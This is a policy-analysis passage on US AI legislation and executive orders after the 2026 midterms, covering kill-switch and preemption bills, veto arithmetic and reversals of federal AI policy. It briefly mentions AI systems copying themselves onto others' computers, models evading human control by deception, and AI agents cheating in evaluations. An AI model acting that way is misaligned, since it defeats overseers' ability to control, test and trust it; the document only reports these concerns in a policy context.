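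Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Moran gave a conservative reason for it. He wants AI to keep advancing and describes human control of it as "stewardship", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, supports the bill but says more work is needed to address the risk of extinction. An off switch would do little against a system that had already copied itself onto other people's computers.

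The draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be illegal if a person did it. Trahan has no Republican partner on the draft, but in the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy have a similar bill about AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lawsuits require no new regulator, so conservatives may find them easier to accept.

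Cantwell's framework is a list of six principles and not yet a bill, but she is in line to chair the committee that would write one. Her earlier bill with the Republican Todd Young relied on voluntary standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, but she now wants enforceable ones.

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both have a Republican sponsor and would bind companies, which is evidence that the parties can agree on more than voluntary rules. But a Republican sponsor doesn't show that a bill has majority support. By mid-November, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from the two parties, in a House of 435 members.

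### The argument over state laws

Obernolte and Trahan began with a broader draft in June 2026, the Great American AI Act. They argued that AI policy would last only if it was "written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Under their compromise, Democrats would get federal safety rules, and companies would get a three-year freeze on many state AI laws.

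Few people liked the exchange. Lieu, the vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, said it would not work because it left too much out (860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*). A safety group told reporters that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption of state laws. Fiefia, a Republican, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

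The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, laws that protect children, or rules for businesses that use AI. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover the same three areas that the act would close to states, so the people who wrote those laws had reason to resist even this version.

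Trahan changed the terms after the election, and her 19 November outline would set a federal minimum while letting states keep stricter laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. She would also place independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, require companies to report near misses, and let the government pause a model when its developer doesn't do enough about a catastrophic risk. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

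This bill supports both claims about party conflict. The Democrats' victory made the proposal stronger, as people who favour a partisan choice would expect. Trahan writes that rules which once seemed the best she could hope for are now "table stakes", the least anyone should accept. But the stronger version may have driven away the Republican who helped to write it, as people who want to keep AI out of party politics would fear.

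The two parties also now have less to trade. Leicht suggested in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that Democrats might refuse a deal in 2026 because they didn't expect federal rules to be better than those California and New York had passed. Now that they control more states, they have even less reason to give up state laws. Republicans who agreed to a federal minimum would accept new regulation without getting the single national standard that the industry wants. But the dispute doesn't entirely follow party lines, since a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September not to override state AI laws, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes.

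### How many Republicans a law would need

From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 260 of the 435 in the House. The House figure is one higher than in late-November tallies, because Jake Johnson has since won the Minnesota recount. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A bill that every Democrat supports would therefore need this much Republican help:

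| What happens | Republicans needed in the House | Republicans needed in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Trump signs the bill | 0 | 4 |
| Trump vetoes the bill and Congress overrides him | 30 | 11 |
| Democrats abolish the filibuster and Trump signs | 0 | 0 |
| Democrats abolish the filibuster and Trump vetoes | 30 | 11 |

As the last row shows, Democrats would gain little by abolishing the filibuster while Trump opposes AI rules, because a bill with the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto already has more than the 60 needed to end a filibuster. With Trump's signature, a bill would need seven fewer Republican senators and 30 fewer Republican members of the House. Abolishing the filibuster would help only with a bill that he is willing to sign but that fewer than four Republican senators support.

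The numbers also depend on Democrats voting together. If five Democratic senators rejected a licensing system for AI, its supporters would need nine Republicans instead of four. Some Democrats are already more cautious about regulation than others. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants rules that also encourage innovation, according to *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

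Eleven Republicans would be a quarter of the party's senators. More than that have voted with Democrats on a related subject. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes measures to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Democrats held 47 seats, so at least 26 Republicans must have voted to advance it. But the bill also changes how the government grants energy permits, which many senators want for other reasons, and it still needed a final vote.

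Supporters of an AI law could also attach it to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, such as the annual defence bill. In late November, members of both parties were trying to do this with limits on chip exports to China. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a House committee had voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill that would let Congress block some chip sales. Trump can veto a defence bill too, as he did in December 2020, when Congress overrode him for the only time in his first term.

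Democrats can do some things about AI without passing a separate AI law. Committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's forecast in the National Law Review. From January they can issue subpoenas. Congress also has to agree on government funding, so Democrats could demand money for testing AI models, or refuse money for lawsuits against state AI laws. A party split doesn't prevent any of this, and may encourage it, but companies can ignore a committee's request much more easily than a law.

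### Predictions of a strong law and of gridlock

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thought four Republican senators would be easy to win over, because the defeat would make them more willing to defy Trump. He also thought Trump might sign the bill, because Trump hates losing and may blame the advisers who told him to oppose AI rules, and because AI companies are becoming less hostile to regulation.

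Foley & Lardner think gridlock is a real possibility because of the veto, the filibuster, disagreements among Democrats and the approaching 2028 presidential campaign. They doubt that Congress will pass a comprehensive law without a major AI incident, and they think laws on children's online safety and chip exports have the best chance of passing. Jones Walker think rules for tracking AI agents and limiting their access could pass because they resemble ordinary computer security.

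Hashim's claim about the Senate is plausible because many Republicans already support some kind of AI rule. His claim about Trump is much more speculative because it depends on how Trump would react to a defeat. The firms' prediction is easier to defend, since most bills fail in any Congress. Foley & Lardner also accept that a poor Republican result could make the administration more willing to compromise, so they and Hashim disagree mainly about how likely that is.

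Events since then have given some support to each. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a group on AI safety and innovation, with Moran as one of its three leaders. But before the election Trump had threatened to "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. He softened this on 20 November, but only for health care, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*. Two days later he wrote that he would find it very hard to work with Chuck Schumer, whom Democrats have since re-elected as their Senate leader. At a conference on 1 December, Fiefia and Alan Butler, a privacy campaigner who wants strong federal rules, doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.

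Democrats may also have little desire to compromise. HeadTopics' *Democratic sweep of competitive Senate elections caps off national rebuke of GOP* reports that Schumer has talked of passing bills on living costs and daring Trump to veto them. If he treats AI the same way, Democrats could pass a strict bill for Trump to veto, then campaign on the veto in 2028. Voters would get a clear choice between the parties, but no law until at least 2029. Trahan opposes waiting that long because she thinks the dangers will arrive sooner.

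Social media shows that Congress can fail to regulate an industry even when both parties are unhappy with it. After the 2016 election, politicians argued for years about what to do with the platforms. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) relays a warning from the technology journalist Casey Newton that Congress never passed meaningful rules and left most of the regulating to judges and juries. Republicans often complained that the companies removed too much content, while Democrats complained that they removed too little, so the parties never united behind a bill.

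## Whether alternating parties make AI policy inconsistent

Federal AI policy changed abruptly when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, and it could do so again in January 2029. Companies and other countries find it harder to rely on rules that may not outlast a president. But the change of party explains only part of the course of federal AI policy since 2023. Trump has also reversed his own position on testing the most powerful models, and much of the work of the government's AI testing centre has continued through two changes of name.

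### Why a common policy is hard to promise

In 1957, Anthony Downs assumed that politicians care only about winning. He concluded that both parties would offer whatever the voter in the middle wanted, and that policy would hardly change after an election. *Macroeconomics and Politics* calls his assumption "fairly extreme".

The economist Alberto Alesina showed in a 1988 article that parties that care about policy as well as winning can't credibly promise moderation. Nothing forces a party to keep such a promise once it is in office, and by then it will prefer its own policy. Voters know this and don't believe the promise, so each party has no reason to depart from the policy it prefers.

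Suppose the strictness of AI rules ranges from 0 to 10. Party A's ideal is 8, Party B's is 2, and each wins half of all elections. A party's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the actual policy and its ideal, so doubling the distance quadruples the dissatisfaction.

| | Policy when A governs | Policy when B governs | Average dissatisfaction of each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party follows its own ideal | 8 | 2 | 18 |
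| Both keep to a common policy | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Both parties would be better off with a constant 5, but the party in office can reduce its dissatisfaction from 9 to 0 for one term by breaking the agreement.

The prospect of future elections can give parties a reason to keep the agreement. In *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-Party System as a Repeated Game*, Alesina (1987) found that concern for reputation or commitment to a common rule could reduce policy swings between parties that disagree about inflation and unemployment. In the AI example, a party that permanently breaks the agreement gains 9 now and expects to lose 9 in every later term. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the party cares about each term at least half as much as the one before. However, a party that expects to win three elections out of four has no reason to keep it, because its average dissatisfaction would be no higher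 without it.

Individual politicians may also care less about the future than their parties do. Alesina and Spear modelled a party as a series of politicians with short careers, and suggested that later candidates could compensate earlier ones for protecting the party's long-term interests. Trump can't serve another term after January 2029, so he has little personal reason to respect a deal that would mainly benefit a future Republican president.

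Evidence from Congress supports the pessimistic version of the theory. In *Credibility and Policy Convergence*, Lee, Moretti and Butler compared House districts that a party had barely won with districts it had barely lost. The districts are nearly alike, but the party has a much better chance at the next election in those it won. If competition forced politicians to compromise, this advantage should have affected how the next representatives from each party voted. In the version published in 2004, the economists reported that it had no effect. But they studied individual votes, and the laws Congress passes are usually compromises.

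Some kinds of policy are also much easier to undo than others. The political scientist George Tsebelis explains this in *Veto Players* (2002) by counting the "veto players", the people or bodies who must agree before a policy can change. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a statute requires several veto players to agree, including any Senate minority large enough to filibuster. The obstacles that delay an AI law would therefore also protect it from repeal.

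Tsebelis adds that policy is more stable when veto players are further apart, because fewer changes suit all of them. Party conflict over AI would then make a statute harder to repeal, but it would make the next president more likely to revoke an executive order. It would also make statutes harder to pass, leaving presidents to make AI policy by executive order, which is less durable.

### How the threat of repeal affects safety spending

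Unstable rules discourage precautions that cost a lot at the start and pay off slowly. Suppose an AI company can spend 100 on a safety-testing laboratory that will last eight years and save it 30 in penalties for each year that a federal rule stands. If the rule lasts all eight years, the company saves 240. If a new president repeals it after two years, the company saves only 60, which is less than the laboratory cost.

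With a 50 percent chance of repeal, the expected saving is half of 240 plus half of 60, or 150, so the laboratory is still worth building. With an 80 percent chance, the expected saving is 48 plus 48, or 96, and the company would lose money on average. (This ignores interest, which would make savings in later years worth less.)

The company could also pay the penalties for two years and build the laboratory only if the rule is still in force. In that case, it would save 180 over the remaining six years, a gain of 80 after subtracting the laboratory's cost.

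| Chance of repeal after two years | Expected saving if it builds now | Expected gain after the cost of 100 | Expected gain if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 140 | 80 |
| 50% | 150 | 50 | 40 |
| 80% | 96 | −4 | 16 |

Once the chance of repeal passes 60 percent, waiting is better than building at once, although building at once is still profitable up to about 78 percent. The threat of repeal can therefore delay a precaution that is worth its cost.

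A real company has other reasons to test its models. It may worry about lawsuits or customers, and it may have to obey the European Union's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Repealing a federal rule would leave these reasons in place. The company might also hire outside testers on yearly contracts, which cost less to end. Nobody seems to have measured how much safety spending AI companies have cut or postponed because they expected a rule to disappear.

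### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden's order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. The text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report:

- their plans for training these models, and how they would keep the training secure
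- who held the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and how they protected them
- the results of tests that look for dangerous abilities, and what they had done about them.

The reporting duty at first applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

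The order explicitly addressed loss of control. Its definition of a covered model included models that could evade "human control or oversight" by deception, and companies initially had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself. But the order didn't require models to pass these tests or let the government stop a company from releasing one that failed. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when Biden left office.

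Trump revoked the order on his first day back. It was 59th on a list of 78 Biden orders and memoranda in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump introduced the list by complaining about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and gave no reason related to AI. The revocation ended the federal duty to report, much as Alesina's theory would predict.

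Trump was more selective about what agencies had already done under Biden's order. Three days later, in order 14179, he told officials to review all of it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). He also had two memoranda on the government's own use of AI rewritten instead of cancelled, and the new versions still required agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" systems.

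Both presidents' orders took their definition of AI from the same statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the defence bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto. The Act has remained in force through two changes of party in the White House, but it mainly coordinates research and requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance, so neither party had much reason to repeal it. A strict law on frontier AI would face far more opposition.

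An earlier change of president had much less effect on AI policy. Biden left in place two orders on AI that Trump had signed in 2019 and 2020, one mostly about research and the other about how agencies use AI. The parties had hardly taken sides on AI at that time. A change of governing party evidently reverses policy only when the two parties also want different things.

### Reversals under the same president

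In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court. Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Trump had ended an earlier federal reporting requirement that January.

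The order added to the uncertainty about state laws. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. Colorado has since repealed and replaced that law, but Democrats governed the state throughout, so this reversal didn't come from a change of party either.

The administration sent Congress its proposed national framework in March 2026, asking for a federal law to replace much of the states' AI regulation. Jones Walker notes that under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. The framework did not change anyone's legal duties because it was only a recommendation.

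A bigger change came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It required the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers of the most capable models could then voluntarily let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order ruled out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence.

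Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier AI before its release. Lewis Brisbois, another law firm, attributed the shift to new frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but criticised the administration for having to redo "something it hastily dismantled in its first year", according to Newsday.

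In September 2026, Trump and the heads or other senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a further voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the main commitments: each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

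The marketing news site PPC Land described the June order as "a full circle, completed in 17 months". That overstates how much it resembles Biden's order:

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Which models? | Initially, those above a training threshold | Those with advanced cyberattack abilities | Signatories' frontier models |
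| Who gets what? | The government gets plans, security details and test results | The government gets access to the model | The company's board gets reports |
| Is loss of control included? | Yes | No | Partly: companies must monitor "alignment" and prevent unintended hacking |

The June order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because it lets government experts test a model themselves instead of reading the company's results. But a developer can refuse, and outsiders can't easily judge the arrangement. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews.

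The Accord most resembles the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to Biden's White House before he signed order 14110. Seven companies made them in July 2023, and eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September, according to a fact sheet copied by Longterm Wiki. Of the six companies that signed Trump's Accord, only xAI had not made the earlier commitments, which already included testing by outsiders before release. The Accord adds the board committee, but it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

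An election can't explain the change between January 2025 and June 2026, because the same president signed both orders. Tsebelis's explanation fits better than Alesina's. When one person makes policy, he can easily change it, and new AI models can prompt him to do so, as can new voters. The Democrats' victory in November left all these orders in place, as Jones Walker notes, and Trump could revoke any of them at any time.

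### One institute with three names

The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute has changed its name more than its work. Shortly before it was first renamed, in June 2025, the administration planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that an early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities. The name it then received, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropped the word "safety". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of its "core mission under a new name". He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and had a reason to present the change as harmless.

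The second renaming followed an order of 29 September 2026 that told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The list of duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly the same as the one the Department of Commerce published in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The government therefore uses "super intelligence" for much the same systems as before, and the new name doesn't mean that it has begun to regulate machines far more intelligent than people.

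The centre's priorities have partly changed since Biden. It now describes itself as industry's main contact in the government and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but doesn't include loss of control among its examples. Yet its staff have published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, and NIST lists new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents while companies train and evaluate models. Both are relevant to whether developers can control what they build.

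An official list of duties also doesn't ensure that anyone has the time or money to perform them. WilmerHale expect the new Congress to ask how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence. A president who wanted to end the centre's work could keep its name but dismiss its experts. Congress could limit the damage by funding their jobs.

Even if the centre's tests stayed the same, voters might trust them less under the other party. The Environmental Protection Agency defended spraying citrus trees with antibiotics under both Trump and Biden. In *Politics of Food*, Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) showed about 4,500 Democrats the same scientific arguments for the spraying, but told half that the agency had made them under Trump and half under Biden. In the Biden group, 28.6 percent wanted the spraying to remain legal, compared with 21.1 percent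 in the Trump group. The experiment included only Democrats, so it can't show whether Republicans would react the same way, but it suggests that some people will judge the same safety test differently under a different president.

### What another country could expect

American policy on the Paris climate agreement has changed with every change of party since 2016. Barack Obama joined the agreement that year without asking the Senate to approve it. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but the agreement's notice rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was back within a month. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026.

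The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 2017 that polarisation causes this kind of problem throughout foreign policy. He said it makes it harder for the parties to agree on a treaty and makes policy swing more when power changes hands, so allies and enemies have less reason to believe long-term American promises. Another political scientist, Rachel Myrick, ran a survey experiment in Britain in which people who read about extreme polarisation in the United States became less positive about working with it in future. A rival would probably start with less trust than Britain, a close ally.

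American policy on AI cooperation has already changed in this way. In 2023, Biden's order promised to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors". The renamed centre's duties now include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Most Republican voters also want the United States to regulate AI independently, so a partner country could not assume that Trump's departure would restore cooperation.

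A treaty would be a stronger commitment than the Paris agreement, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans if all 100 senators voted. Even then it might not last. The Senate approved a treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. His withdrawal was not purely partisan, since American officials had been making the same accusation since Obama's presidency.

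The danger to a partner country depends on what it gives up. If Britain shared test results with the United States and a new president ended the arrangement, Britain would lose useful information but could go on testing. China would risk more by agreeing to stop training its most powerful models, because if the United States later resumed, China would have lost years of progress to its main rival. No other country left the Paris agreement during the first American absence, but cutting emissions while another country pollutes doesn't carry the military risk of halting AI training while a rival continues.

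A rival would therefore want an agreement that protects it if the next election changes the other country's policy. It might insist on inspections, a long notice period and the right to resume training as soon as the other side does. That right to resume would encourage both countries to keep their projects ready to restart, making the halt less secure. A long notice period would not guarantee compliance. The Paris Agreement's rules kept the United States a member for nearly all of Trump's first term, but he had stopped carrying out its commitments long before the exit took effect. Inspections under an AI agreement would therefore have to continue during the notice period.

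China could break an agreement as well. It has one ruling party and few veto players, so its policy may stay the same for decades and then change very quickly. American elections at least give partners some warning of when a reversal may come.

### When reversal is an advantage

Inconsistent policy isn't always a failure of democracy. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. Supporters of responsible party government want parties to keep such promises. Probably few people voted for Trump because of that promise, but keeping the order for the sake of consistency would have meant ignoring his own supporters.

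Whether stability is good also depends on the policy. People who want strict AI rules may regret losing Biden's reporting duty, but they would be glad if a president in 2029 revoked Executive Order 14365 and withdrew the government from cases against state AI laws. If Congress passed a weak statute that overrode state AI laws, the filibuster and the veto would make it as hard to repeal as a strong one.

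Governments especially need to be able to change AI policy, because nobody knows which rules will work. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations could miss dangerous models once developers learn to train them with less computation. The June 2026 order shows that an administration can react to a new model without waiting for Congress or an election.

Reversing a policy corrects a mistake only if someone has found that the policy was a mistake. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after it was issued, before the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rules, so there was little evidence of whether the reports were useful. Although a government can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict, it can't correct a mistake that leads to extinction.

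Congress could write the duty to report and test into a statute and let an agency adjust the details. Biden's order had similar flexibility on a small scale, since its training threshold applied only until the Commerce Department replaced it. A new president couldn't repeal such a statute alone, but a hostile commerce secretary could set the threshold so high that no model reached it.
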